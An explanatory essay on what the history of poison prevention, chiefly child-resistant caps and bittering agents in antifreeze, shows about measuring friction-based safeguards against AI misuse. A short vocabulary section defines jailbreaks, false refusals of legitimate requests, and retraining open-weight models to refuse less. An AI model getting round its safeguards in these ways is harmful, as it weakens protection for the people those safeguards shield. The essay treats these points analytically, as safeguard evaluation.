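# What Consumer Poisoning Prevention Shows About Friction-Based Safeguards Against AI Misuse

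## What friction is, and how its effects are measured

Friction-based safeguards make a harmful act slower, harder, more expensive or more unpleasant without making it impossible. For example, a safety cap on a pill bottle will probably make a toddler give up, but it delays an adult by only a few seconds. Similarly, someone whom an AI chatbot declines to help culture a dangerous virus can still try a library, a colleague or a different chatbot, but has lost some time.

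The US Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, and since then regulators and manufacturers in several countries have changed the caps, taste, pack sizes and sales rules of dangerous household products. Hospitals, registrars of deaths and poison hotlines kept counts, so researchers can often check whether a measure worked. AI companies adopted their safeguards only in the past few years, and outsiders have far less evidence for judging them. How much the poisoning record can teach us about AI safeguards depends on what the counts include, which is less obvious than it looks.

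### Friction and the other ways to prevent harm

Friction is one of several ways to reduce the harm from antifreeze, whose usual main ingredient, ethylene glycol, tastes sweet and is highly toxic. Manufacturers can switch to a less toxic liquid, as *Clinical Features of Reported Ethylene Glycol Exposures in the United States* (Jobson, Hogan and colleagues, 2015) suggested, or print a warning on the label. Hospitals can treat victims with an antidote. Friction instead makes the antifreeze harder to swallow, for example with a cap that small children struggle to open or a bittering agent, a very bitter additive meant to make people stop swallowing.

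William Haddon Jr, one of the founders of injury epidemiology, drew up a list of ten such strategies. *An Injury Prevention Perspective on the Childhood Obesity Epidemic* describes the list as running from preventing the hazard to rehabilitating the injured. Haddon also sorted measures by when they act. *A life course approach to injury prevention* gives the example of a car crash, in which good brakes act before the event and seatbelts during it. A safety cap acts before a poisoning, while a bittering agent acts during one, because nobody tastes it until some of the product is in the mouth.

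The distinction matters when working out why deaths fell. If deaths from a product halve in the decade after it gets a new cap, but hospitals acquired a better antidote in the same decade, the cap may have done nothing. Whether a measure counts as friction or removal can also depend on circumstances. Banning a pesticide removes a hazard if nothing else on sale serves the same purpose, but it only inconveniences a buyer who can easily get an equivalent.

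Behavioural scientists also study friction, mostly in paperwork and commerce. *Sludge and transaction costs* adopts a definition of "sludge" as friction that is excessive or unjustified. Valid reasons for making something harder include security and help with self-control. A safeguard against poisoning or AI misuse can therefore have a justified aim and still become sludge if it creates excessive friction for the many people who never meant any harm.

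### Exposures, serious injuries and deaths

Poisoning studies mainly count reported exposures, serious injuries and deaths. A reported exposure is any actual or suspected contact with a substance that someone tells a poison centre about. It may not be a poisoning, since a parent who finds a child beside an open bottle may call to be safe. Counts of serious injuries come from hospital records or from the severity grades that poison centres assign. The *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System* (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023) sets out the American grades. A "major effect" threatens life or leaves significant lasting disability or disfigurement, a moderate effect is less severe but usually calls for some treatment, and a minor effect passes quickly. Counts of deaths come mainly from death certificates.

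Children aged five or under account for 40% of reported poisoning exposures in the United States, according to the National Safety Council, but adults account for 91% of emergency department visits for poisoning and 99% of deaths. Intent explains part of the gap. In 2024, 7.6% of intentional exposures resulted in a major effect or death, compared with 0.3% of unintentional ones, according to figures in *National poison center statistics, 2024*.

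The antifreeze data show that a safeguard's measured effect can depend on whether exposures or deaths are counted. Jobson and colleagues found 45,097 reported exposures to ethylene glycol between 2006 and 2013, with 1,672 major effects and 154 deaths. Accidents made up 84% of the exposures but only ten of the deaths. A measure that halved accidental exposures and the resulting deaths, with no effect on other cases, would have prevented about 19,000 exposures (42% of the total) but only five deaths (3%). A measure that worked only on people who meant to harm themselves would greatly reduce deaths but barely change the total number of exposures.

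A safeguard can also make exposures less severe without making them less frequent. Jobson and colleagues raise this possibility for bittering agents. A child who spits out the first mouthful swallows less than one who keeps drinking, but the parent calls the poison centre either way. The exposure count would then stay flat while the injuries became milder.

Even when the outcome is deaths, the most reliable one to measure, researchers have to choose which deaths a safeguard could plausibly have prevented, and that choice is open to argument. The United States recorded 75,791 fatal poisonings in 2024, and the National Safety Council attributes the rise over the preceding decade largely to opioid overdoses. A rule about household cleaners could work perfectly without visibly changing a total that large.

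### Poison centres and what they miss

A poison centre is a free telephone service, open day and night, where nurses, pharmacists and doctors trained in toxicology advise the public and hospital staff. The United States has more than fifty. Their staff record each case as they handle it, call back to find out how the patient fared, and upload the record, usually within minutes, to a shared database called the National Poison Data System. America's Poison Centers (2026), the centres' national association, reported 2,092,689 human exposures for 2024. In 83% of them, the substance was harmless or nearly so, or had at most a minor effect. Callers managed two-thirds of the exposures at home or wherever they happened.

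Most callers have no legal duty to report, so the database includes only the exposures people choose to report. Gummin and colleagues call this "numerator data" because the number of reports is known but the number of exposures in the population is not. A fall in reports can therefore mean fewer poisonings or fewer phone calls. Reported exposures have declined since mid-2007, so a safety measure introduced in 2008 would look mildly successful even if it had no effect. Gummin and colleagues attribute the decline to people using the centres less for minor incidents, and suggest a falling birth rate, a preference for text over voice calls and reliance on the internet as possible reasons.

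Estimates of how much goes unreported are rough, and most are old. *Infographic supporting information*, a note behind a public graphic about an online poison service, compares the centres' totals with other records and estimates that more than 40% of all exposures and 59.5% of emergency department visits for drug poisoning go unreported. The centres directly recorded 1,559 poisoning deaths in 2014, while death certificates showed 51,966, so 97% were missing from the centres' count. This gap is to be expected, because no one has a reason to call for treatment advice when a person is found dead at home.

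Reported cases are not a representative sample. *Rapid Turnaround Time for Toxic Alcohol Testing* warns that clinicians may not report straightforward cases to a poison centre, so the hospital reports may make poisonings look more complex than they usually are. *National Poison Center Trends in GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Exposures Following FDA Approval* notes that heavy media attention to these weight-loss drugs may have made people readier to call, whatever the true number of incidents. It adds that centres often record the outcome of a case at their last contact with the patient, which can be before the patient leaves hospital. Many cases have no known outcome. Fewer than half of the 45,097 antifreeze exposures had one that the researchers could use.

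Still, poison center calls can rise and fall with deaths even when they miss most of them. *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths* found that calls about methadone, an opioid, could predict 77% of the variation in methadone deaths. That is good evidence for one drug, and a reason to keep using the data. It is sensible to trust the calls more for trends than for totals, and to check them against hospital records and death certificates where those exist. The Institute of Medicine's *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004) observed that no single data system captures everything.

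### Four ways to test a safeguard

The simplest test is the laboratory panel test, in which researchers give a product to a group of volunteers, often small children, and record how many open it within a set time. This shows how well the barrier works under controlled conditions, but not what happens in a home where someone has left the cap off. AI developers run a similar test when they send a model several hundred dangerous requests and count how many it declines.

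A before-and-after comparison sets real-world harm in the years before a measure against harm in the years after. *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* (Qin, 2020) reports that accidental poisoning by medicines and household chemicals killed 216 American children under five in 1972 and 17 in 2018. The drop is real and large, but the official codes for causes of death changed in 1979 and again in 1999, and Qin urges caution in comparing figures across the later change. The recent counts may also include deaths from illegal drugs or wild mushrooms, which child-resistant caps could not have prevented. Much else about childhood and medicine also changed over those 46 years.

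An interrupted time series deals with part of this difficulty. Researchers fit a trend to the period before the measure, project it forward, and compare the projection with what happened. If deaths were already falling by 5% a year, they credit the measure only with a fall beyond that. Other events at about the same time, such as a recession or a new treatment, can still distort the estimate. Researchers can reduce that risk by following a comparison group, such as neighbouring states that passed no such law.

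In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which groups, such as villages, get the safeguard. They assign whole groups because a measure in one household can affect the neighbours and a shop serves everyone nearby. With enough groups, those with and without the safeguard should otherwise differ only by chance, so this design gives the best evidence about cause. But studying rare outcomes requires a very large trial. If an outcome affects one person in ten thousand each year, a trial with 100,000 people will have about ten cases a year, too few to detect anything but a very strong effect.

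### Displacement

All of these designs can mislead if researchers count harm from the protected product alone, because blocked users may move to another product, method or supplier that serves the same purpose. This is called displacement. If deaths from the product fall while deaths from its substitute rise, researchers who study only the product will count the safeguard as a success. They also need to measure harm from the likely substitutes and total harm. Counting users is not enough, because the substitute may be safer or more dangerous than what it replaced.

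The important word in the definition is "purpose". A two-year-old has no particular purpose for a bottle of cleaner and will not look for a substitute if it is locked away. In the 2024 figures, 99.2% of exposures among children under six were unintentional, compared with 35.6% among teenagers. Older people more often have a purpose, and some will still pursue it if the cupboard is locked. Means restriction tries to prevent suicide by making a method less available or less deadly, in the hope that many people in a crisis will not turn to another method, or will survive the one they turn to. Whether they do has to be established with evidence in each case.

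### The AI vocabulary

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Developers train these models to decline some requests, in whole or in part, which is called a refusal. A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Models and filters both make mistakes. A false refusal occurs when either one blocks a legitimate request, such as a virologist's question about a vaccine. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way to get a blocked answer from a safeguarded model.

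In an identity check, the developer asks who a customer is, or what they want the system for, before granting access. Releasing a system only to people who have passed such a check is called managed access. It resembles a pharmacist's counter more than a safety cap, since the product can stay at full strength for those who pass.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model acquires in training, and use them to run and alter the model. The download does not include the developer's filter and identity check. Users can choose to install similar safeguards, but they can also retrain the model to refuse less. Open-weight models are therefore the obvious place to look for displacement in AI.

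The effects of AI safeguards are also hard to measure. A developer can count blocked requests, but that count combines requests from malicious people, requests from curious people, and harmless requests refused by mistake, much as calls to a poison centre include both poisonings and scares. Researchers try to get closer to harm by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Uplift still measures ability rather than injuries or deaths, and for the gravest misuses everyone hopes there will never be any injuries or deaths to count.

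### What to ask of any safeguard

The same questions apply to a bottle cap and to a chatbot:

- Whom did it stop? A fall in the total may come entirely from one group, such as toddlers, while another carries on as before.
- How determined were those people? A few seconds' delay can defeat a small child or an idle impulse, and may mean little to someone with a plan and a free afternoon.
- Was a substitute near? It might be another bottle in the same cupboard, another shop on the same street, or another model one download away.
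- Who bore the cost? Somebody with arthritis struggles with the cap, and a researcher with a proper reason to ask gets the false refusal. These costs rarely appear in the figures for prevented harm, so someone has to go and look for them.
- Which outcome did anyone measure? Success in a panel test, fewer calls, fewer admissions and fewer deaths are four separate findings, and evidence for one of them is often all there is.

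## Child-resistant packaging for medicines and household chemicals

Child-resistant packaging has one of the longest records of mortality data of any friction measure against poisoning. Most adults can open it within a set time, but most young children cannot. American regulators first required it for aspirin, which had become a danger to small children partly because a manufacturer had made it taste good.

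### Flavoured aspirin and the 1970 Act

Around 1948 the American company Plough launched St. Joseph Aspirin for Children, a low-strength tablet with a flavour that children loved. By 1951 preschool children accounted for 80% of aspirin deaths, according to Bunk's *‘Candy Aspirin,’ Safety Caps, and the History of Children’s Drugs*, an excerpt from a book by the historian Cynthia Connolly. Brands differed in strength, so even a careful parent could make a mistake. Plough and its competitors denied that the product was unsafe and argued that if anything needed to change, it was the education of parents.

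In the 1960s, much of the aspirin poisoning among young children came from the flavoured children's version. Palmisano's *Targeted Intervention in the Control of Accidental Drug Overdoses by Children* gives figures that poison centres reported to a national clearinghouse for 1964 and 1965, when 1,062 young children were admitted to hospital after swallowing baby aspirin and 101 after swallowing adult aspirin. Nearly half of the baby aspirin cases were two-year-olds. Taste may not explain all of the tenfold gap, because families with small children were also more likely to keep baby aspirin at home.

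Jay Arena, a paediatrician at Duke University, had meanwhile been pressing drug companies to adopt a child-resistant cap. In 1958, St. Joseph's aspirin became the first medicine sold with a safety cap, according to Duke University's *Safety Cap invention flyer* (1958). Other companies did not have to use one. In 1966 James Goddard, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called manufacturers, poison centres and health officials to a conference, where the manufacturers agreed to put fewer children's tablets in each bottle. The limit would reduce the harm if a child got into a bottle, but would not make the bottle harder to open. Palmisano calls the agreed limit arbitrary, since the FDA had asked for a lower one, which Canada adopted.

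The conference also led to work on caps, and two field trials supported the case for a law. *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), a guide for health professionals from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes both trials. Between 1967 and 1970, patients around two military bases in Washington State received their prescriptions in containers that they had to push and turn at the same time. Researchers recorded 27 accidental ingestions by children, 87% fewer than the 210 they had expected. In Essex County, Ontario, ten years of vigorous public education had achieved little, but ingestions fell about as sharply as in Washington once pharmacists put prescription tablets and capsules in child-resistant containers.

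The figure of 210 was a projection, so the result depends on how accurately the researchers estimated what would have happened without the new container. A military health service could also supply the container to a whole population, which ordinary pharmacies later struggled to do. But an effect that large is hard to attribute to a bad projection, and the Ontario experience suggests that the container prevented poisonings that advice to parents had not. Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in December 1970. The FDA enforced it until 1973, when the new CPSC took over.

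### The children's panel and the adults' panel

Congress defined child-resistant packaging by how difficult it is for people to use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* (1973), it must be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open, or to get a harmful amount out of, "within a reasonable time", but "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The definition expressly allows that some children may get in. The CPSC may not prescribe a particular design, so a manufacturer can sell any cap that passes the test. Liquid laundry packets, by contrast, were later subject to design standards.

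In the children's test, a tester takes two children aged 42 to 51 months to a quiet, familiar place, such as a spot in their nursery school, gives each an identical closed pack and asks them to try to open it. They have five minutes, during which they may bang the pack, pry at it, talk about it and watch each other. The tester gently encourages any child who gives up, but offers no reward and must not present the task as a game or a race. If either pack is still closed after five minutes, the tester opens another one in front of the children at normal speed, without explaining how, and tells them they may use their teeth. They then have five more minutes.

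To pass, a reclosable pack must keep out at least 85% of children in the first five minutes, before the demonstration, and at least 80% over the full ten. Testers use groups of 50 children and stop once the result is clear. A pack passes after the first group if no more than three children have opened it in the first five minutes and no more than five in ten minutes. It fails if at least 11 have opened it in the first five minutes or at least 15 in ten. If the result falls in between, testers add another group, up to a total of 200 children. With all 200 tested, the pack passes if no more than 30 have opened it in the first five minutes and no more than 40 in ten. The rule for passing early is fairly strict. If 20% of all children could open a pack, it would pass on the first group at most about one time in twenty.

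A safety cap can therefore be legal even if one child in five opens it within ten minutes. The standard measures delay, and its test is in some ways harder on the cap than home use. The children tested are older than most of those who get poisoned, since one- and two-year-olds account for 65% of emergency department visits for accidental poisoning among under-fives. Testers also ask the children to open the bottle, show them how and encourage them. In other ways the test is easier on the cap, because at home nobody takes the bottle away after ten minutes and an adult may not have closed it properly.

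The adult panel checks that legitimate users can open the package, because locking them out is the packaging equivalent of a false refusal by an AI. The panel originally had 100 people aged 18 to 45, 90 of whom had to open and properly close the package within five minutes. Few people that age have much trouble with their hands. When the CPSC later tested packages on adults up to age 75, many participants, especially the older ones, could not open them. In *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), the commission replaced the younger panel with 100 people aged 50 to 70. The change took effect in 1998, and the younger panel now tests only aerosols and products that must come in metal containers.

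Half of the current 100-person panel must be 60 or over, and 70% must be women. Each person works alone, with only the instructions a customer would get, and has five minutes to open and close the pack. They then have one minute to do the same with an identical pack. At least 90 people must open the first pack and both open and close the second in time. The second attempt is a good idea, since people who need four minutes to open a bottle every morning will probably start leaving the cap off.

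The test panel leaves out many of the people who have the most trouble opening packs. It includes nobody over 70, and testers may not recruit anyone with an obvious disability. If a participant cannot open the test pack in the first five minutes, the tester hands over two ordinary containers without safety features. Anyone who cannot open both, in a minute each, is replaced and not counted. This screening makes sense if the aim is to measure the difficulty that the safety feature adds, but it also means that a pack can pass even if someone with severe arthritis cannot open it.

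The law makes exemptions for people who have trouble opening child-resistant packaging. A manufacturer may sell one size of a product in an ordinary pack if the label says it is for households without young children. Patients can ask for an ordinary cap on a prescription. These exemptions put easy-to-open medicine in the homes of older people, who may not live with young children but have grandchildren who visit.

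### How much of the fall in deaths is due to caps

Qin reported that accidental poisoning deaths among under-fives fell from 216 in 1972 to 17 in 2018. The rate fell from 12.64 per million to 0.86. But deaths had been falling long before there was a law. *Childhood Poisonings*, a 1985 update from the US Centers for Disease Control, puts the peak at 456 deaths in 1959. On these counts, annual deaths fell by 240 in the 13 years before safety caps became compulsory for any product, and by 199 in the 46 years after.

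Several measures could have caused the earlier fall. The first American poison centre opened in 1953, and there were hundreds by the end of the 1960s. A 1960 law required warnings on hazardous household products. Manufacturers began selling aspirin in smaller bottles. Paediatricians urged parents to keep ipecac, a syrup that causes vomiting, which doctors then regarded as good first aid. None of these measures stopped in 1972, so some of the later fall would surely have happened without child-resistant caps.

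Deaths did fall faster after 1972, however. Between 1959 and 1972 they dropped by an average of nearly 6% a year. At that pace there would have been about 170 deaths in 1976, but there were 105. This is a very crude interrupted time series, since the trend is drawn through two points and 1972 may have been a bad year. It does suggest that something new was reducing deaths just as the first safety-cap rules were coming in.

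Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, tried much more carefully to isolate the packaging's effect. He used regression, which estimates how much of a change goes with each of several factors. His study of prescription medicines covered deaths from 1964 to 1992, including the ten years before the 1974 prescription rule. He adjusted for changes in how much medicine people used, since more pills in homes give children more chances to find them. He also adjusted for the long-term decline in children's deaths from all accidents, as a proxy for better emergency care, safer homes and other changes.

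According to CPSC's summary, child-resistant packaging reduced deaths from oral prescription medicines by up to 1.4 per million children a year, which is up to 45% below the rate Rodgers expected without the rule. That equals about 24 fewer deaths a year, or about 460 between 1974 and 1992. A similar study of aspirin estimated a 34% reduction, or about 90 fewer deaths between 1973 and 1990.

These are probably the best estimates available, but they have weaknesses. The rule was national, so there was no state without safety caps to compare with. The general accident trend doesn't reflect progress specific to poisoning, such as the spread of poison centres or a new antidote. The "up to" figure is also the top of a range. The effect of the caps is harder to isolate for aspirin, because smaller bottles arrived only a few years earlier, and in the 1980s doctors began telling parents not to give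 children aspirin because of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. Rodgers also worked for the agency whose rule he was evaluating, which doesn't justify dismissing his work but is a good reason to want someone else to repeat it.

Together, the two studies' estimates come to roughly 1.7 fewer deaths per million children a year. The death rate from all accidental poisonings of under-fives fell by about 10.5 per million between 1972 and 1992, so safety caps on aspirin and prescription medicines would explain about a sixth of the decline. Caps on drain cleaner, lighter fuel and other household chemicals, which neither study covered, presumably explain some more, but the regressions don't support crediting the Act with the whole decline.

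The CPSC says that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and prescription medicines has saved more than 900 children since the early 1970s, but the estimates from the two regressions add up to only about 550. The rest seems to come from assuming that the caps kept saving lives at a similar rate after the study periods ended. That is plausible, but neither study tested it.

### The lulling effect

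The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps had done no good and some harm. He described a lulling effect, in which people take less care because they believe a safety device protects them. A parent who thinks the bottle is childproof may leave it on the kitchen counter instead of a high shelf, and one who finds the cap a nuisance may leave it off. Viscusi added that people do not take precautions one product at a time, so a family that stops worrying about the medicine cupboard becomes less careful with everything in it, including products with ordinary caps.

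Viscusi examined poisoning rates and found no change in the trend for aspirin after the 1972 rule. Poisonings by painkillers as a group rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, though painkillers other than aspirin, such as acetaminophen (paracetamol), were not required to have safety caps for most of that time. Increased sales explained part of the rise. Viscusi attributed the remaining 47% to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972, which he calculated amounted to 3,500 extra poisonings a year. The rounded rates give a figure slightly above 3,000, so the calculation holds up. He saw a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products.

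Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that reprints Viscusi's conclusion, overstates the finding by reporting the 3,500 poisonings as 3,500 deaths. In 1980, accidental poisonings of every kind killed 73 American children under five.

Viscusi was plainly right that adults left caps off. Palmisano, who thought the Act a success, wrote of "many disquieting reports" that growing numbers of adults were not closing the containers properly, and named mishandling by adults as the biggest remaining problem. The argument that this led to 3,500 extra poisonings is much weaker. An "unexplained" shift is whatever change the factors in the model don't account for, and family life changed in many ways in the 1970s. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi (1985) conceded that he could not separate the regulation's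 contribution from other shifts in behaviour at the time.

Rodgers counted deaths, while Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which are mild, so their results conflict less directly than they appear to. Both could be right if caps, like bittering agents, made poisonings milder without making them rarer. If a cap slowed a child down, an adult might arrive after the child had swallowed two tablets rather than twenty. Smaller bottles would have the same effect. Rodgers's work is therefore strong evidence against the idea that safety caps increased deaths, but much weaker evidence about whether they reduced poisonings.

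Nonfatal injuries provide a better check on Viscusi. CDC cites a CPSC study of emergency department visits by children under five. For products that required safety caps, visits fell from 5.7 per 1,000 children in 1973 to 3.4 in 1978, a drop of 40%. For other products, they rose from 1.8 to 1.9. If the caps had lulled parents into carelessness with all products, visits for those other products should have risen much more. Even if lulling caused the entire increase, it offset only about 4% of the reduction.

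Those figures start in 1973, after the aspirin rule, so they cannot show whether visits were already falling at the same rate before it. Viscusi's claim was about a break in the trend, which a comparison of two years cannot refute. A rise in acetaminophen poisonings could also be hidden within the fairly flat total for all products without caps. Still, the fall in visits for products with caps is large, the products without caps provide a rough comparison group, and the pattern is what we would expect if caps worked. Lulling probably happened in many homes, but the evidence that it cancelled out the benefit of caps is poor.

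In 2023, no American child under five died of an accidental poisoning that officials coded to non-opioid painkillers, the group that includes aspirin, acetaminophen and ibuprofen. That same year, emergency departments treated an estimated 4,900 children under five who had gotten into acetaminophen. Small children still often get hold of these drugs but almost never die from them. Safety caps explain only part of this, even though acetaminophen now requires one too, because hospitals also have an antidote for acetaminophen.

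### Pills that are no longer in the bottle

A child-resistant cap can't keep a child from pills that an adult has already taken out of the container. *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, by Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, examined how often that happens. For eight months in 2017, staff at five poison centres in Arizona, Florida and Georgia questioned callers about children aged five or under who had got hold of pills while no adult was watching. They asked where the pills had been, whose they were, and why they were not in the closed original container. Of 7,252 eligible callers, 4,496 took part.

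In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription medicines, someone had removed the pills from their original packaging before the child found them. The figure was 20.8% for over-the-counter medicines and supplements. Children found loose pills, in no container, in nearly half of the cases involving medicines for attention deficit disorder and 43% of those involving opioids. Epilepsy and diabetes medicines were more often in a different container. Among 489 cases in which someone had moved pills to another container, two-thirds involved a pill organiser and a fifth involved a plastic bag.

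Grandparents' medicines accounted for 31% of the prescription cases but only 8% of the other cases. Grandparents had moved the pills to another container in 24% of cases, compared with 8.5% for parents. More than half of the time, grandparents did this to remember to take them, while parents mentioned travel almost as often as memory. Loose pills had usually fallen on the floor, or someone had left them out by accident or was just about to take them. When the pills were for another child, 65% of callers said someone had been getting ready to take one.

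These families had good reasons for taking pills out of the original bottle, and were rarely reckless. A pill organiser is a sensible tool for a person with six prescriptions. But few organisers meet the child-resistant standard, and a safety cap only protects pills that are kept in the bottle.

The survey cannot show how many poisonings child-resistant caps prevent, because people don't call a poison centre when a cap stops a toddler. The calls cover only cases in which the barrier failed or was absent. If caps worked perfectly on every closed bottle, all the calls would be about pills outside a closed bottle, and the caps would look irrelevant. The survey also misses some of the more serious cases: 26% of the calls from people who did not take part came from healthcare settings, compared with 13% of those from people who did.

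Child-resistant packaging does not always keep children out, even when medicine stays in its original container. Children got over-the-counter products that require such packaging from the original container in 71% of cases, not far below the 79% for products that do not require it. Some of those containers were presumably open, and in other cases the child may have had enough time to open them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people take many of these products several times a day, so they often leave the bottle on a bedside table or kitchen counter.

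Grandparents' medicines were a known problem long before 2017. In a 1986 survey of 2,015 accidental ingestions of prescription drugs, CPSC found that 31% of the medicines belonged to someone outside the child's immediate family, and that these were among the most toxic. Investigators found caps that were loose or missing, and medicines that had never had a safety cap. The survey was one reason for testing packs on older adults. Three decades later, grandparents' pills made up about the same share of prescription cases, which is discouraging, although the two surveys measured slightly different things.

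Pharmacists also contributed to the failures. Some did not know that the law applied to them, and a survey in one area in the 1980s found that nearly a third of pharmacies were not using child-resistant containers for prescriptions. But a pharmacist writing in U.S. Pharmacist recalled stocking both kinds of cap, then deciding to put safety caps on everything unless a customer asked otherwise. Some older customers with arthritis forgot to ask and went home with a bottle they struggled to open. Using safety caps by default was best for visiting grandchildren only if these customers did not then leave the cap off.

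### Protecting each pill, or each mouthful

Unit-dose packaging puts a barrier around each pill by sealing every tablet in its own pocket. A child who opens one pocket gets one tablet and must start again for the next. In 1981, Palmisano recommended this packaging, together with an outer safety cap, for the most dangerous medicines, so that a toddler could not swallow a handful at once. Manufacturers mostly objected to the cost.

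Unit-dose packaging also makes pills less likely to end up loose. A dropped packet spills nothing, and someone who wants to leave a tablet beside a dinner plate can tear off one sealed pocket. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies linking this packaging with fewer poison centre calls and emergency visits for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, and thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. These studies look at real poisonings, but other changes made around the same time as the switch in packaging could have contributed to the drop. Packaging that works for a patient on one drug may also fail for a patient on six, who could well empty all the pockets into a pill organiser. Agarwal and colleagues suggest perforated packs with pockets small enough to fit in the organiser still sealed.

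For liquids, the equivalent is a flow restrictor, a fitting in the neck of the bottle that lets out only a little at a time. It still works when an adult has forgotten to secure the cap. Federal rules have long required restricted flow, as well as a safety cap, for certain furniture polishes. Packaging Digest's *Packaging that restricts the amount of medication dispensed could reduce child poisonings* (2011) reports that Randall Bond and colleagues studied the records of 544,133 children aged five or under and argued for using flow restrictors on medicines. Flow restrictors cannot solve most of the problem, however, because pills and other solid medicines account for about 70% of emergency visits by young children who got into medicine unsupervised.

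Congress has since given the FDA the power to require specific packaging for opioids and other drugs with a high risk of abuse. Opioids are a sensible place to start because they are often left out loose and can kill a small child quickly. Of the eight life-threatening or otherwise severe cases in the 2017 survey, four involved short-acting opioids or the related painkiller tramadol, and a fifth involved methadone.

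### Deaths since 2018

The long decline in poisoning deaths among children under five ended in 2018. Deaths rose to 59 in 2021 and 97 in 2022, then fell slightly to 90 in 2023 (Bragg, 2025, *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*). They had not been this high since 1991. Officials coded 66 of the 90 deaths in 2023 (73%) to narcotics and hallucinogens, a category that consists largely of opioids, up from ten in 2018.

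About as many young children were being poisoned as before, but more of them were dying. Emergency departments treated an estimated 62,600 children under five for accidental poisoning in 2021 and 67,000 in 2023, a change well within the margin of error. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* (2024), Feldman, one of the CPSC's commissioners, wrote that the rise in deaths was "likely attributable to one thing", the illegal opioid fentanyl. The staff report he was commenting on did not name a cause. His explanation fits the timing and the fact that emergency visits for narcotic medicines declined in 2023 while deaths in the narcotics category kept rising.

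If Feldman is right, most of the increase has no bearing on safety caps, because illegal drugs do not come with them. Bragg nevertheless repeats an assurance from earlier reports that the number of deaths involving products within the CPSC's remit is "likely close to" the total. That was reasonable when the total was about 25 a year, but it is hard to reconcile with a year in which nearly three-quarters of the deaths were in the narcotics category. Deaths outside that category also rose, from 7 in 2018 to 24 in 2023, though some of those could be opioid deaths that officials recorded as involving an unspecified drug. The CPSC's staff have not yet done the detailed review of death certificates needed to find out how many of the 90 children had opened, or found open, something that should have had a safety cap.

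## Bittering agents in antifreeze

A bittering agent is mixed into the antifreeze itself, so in principle it can still protect a child when someone forgets to close the child-resistant cap. In 1991 Oregon passed the first American law requiring a bittering agent in antifreeze. Sixteen other states followed, and in 2012 manufacturers agreed to add one nationwide. By then researchers had shown that small children dislike the taste, but also that antifreeze poisonings were no rarer or milder where the law required a bittering agent.

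### Why bitterness acts late

The usual bittering agent is denatonium benzoate, one of the most bitter substances known, often sold as Bitrex. Humans reject bitter tastes from birth, perhaps because many natural poisons are bitter. *Age-Related Differences in Bitter Taste and Efficacy of Bitter Blockers* suggests that the receptors that detect poisons may be most sensitive in childhood, when accidental poisoning is most likely.

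But denatonium has no colour or smell, as the National Safety Council's *Children's Acute Poisoning Prevention* notes, so it cannot act before the first mouthful. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1110, The Engine Coolant and Antifreeze Bittering Agent Act of 2005* (2006) is the transcript of a hearing on a proposed national law, at which Jacqueline Elder of the CPSC explained what follows from this. The agency advised against relying on bitterness in anything that can kill or seriously injure after a swallow or two. The best candidates were products that do little damage in the first few mouthfuls and much more after that. (The emetics that manufacturers add to some weedkillers act even later, once the product is in the stomach.)

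Antifreeze was an awkward candidate for a bittering agent because, as Jobson and colleagues point out, even small volumes of ethylene glycol are toxic. Yet the poison centres' national association, after evaluating 3.8 million child poisonings, had listed antifreeze among the few products to which it thought makers should add one.

### Tests with soapy water and orange juice

In *Research on the Effectiveness of Denatonium Benzoate as a Deterrent* (1982), Berning, Griffith and Wild offered 108 children aged 18 to 47 months either a weak, soapy-tasting liquid or the same liquid with denatonium added. Children given the bitter version drank significantly less, were less likely to accept a second taste, and more often showed immediate and intense dislike. The researchers expected bittering a liquid detergent to reduce the likelihood of accidents involving several swallows, but not to eliminate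 them.

Sibert and Frude (1991), in *Bittering agents in the prevention of accidental poisoning*, offered bittered orange juice to 33 children aged 17 to 36 months. Thirty drank some, and seven of those took more than 10 grams, or about two teaspoons. Sibert and Frude considered this a success and recommended denatonium for household products of mild to moderate toxicity, although nearly a quarter of the children who tasted the juice kept drinking it.

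There was little other evidence of this kind. Klein-Schwartz (1991), in *Denatonium benzoate*, found only three studies in children, one of which gave too little data to analyse. Each child had a single session with limited time to drink. Klein-Schwartz accepted that denatonium makes children drink less under those conditions, but thought its role in preventing serious poisonings had "yet to be defined".

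### Poisonings after the state laws

Mullins and Horowitz (2004), in *Was it necessary to add bitrex (denatonium benzoate) to automotive products?*, used the state poison centre's records to assess Oregon's law. The law covered antifreeze and windscreen washer fluid, which can contain methanol, another toxic alcohol. Between 1987 and 2003, the centre recorded 332 exposures to antifreeze and 117 to washer fluid among children under six. The yearly number did not change after 1995, which the review treats as the start of the requirement.

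No child died or suffered a major effect before or after that date. Doctors gave ten children ethanol, an older antidote, while they waited for laboratory results, and gave two others fomepizole, the newer one. Only one of these children tested positive for the suspected poison, at a level too low to be toxic. The reviewers also checked coroners' reports from 1994 to 1997 for deaths the poison centre might have missed and found none.

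The review could not have shown that bittering saved lives, because there were no deaths before the law. The number of reported exposures did not change, but this is also weak evidence, since parents call poison centers even about a single sip. The review does show that Oregon had almost no serious childhood poisoning from these products to prevent.

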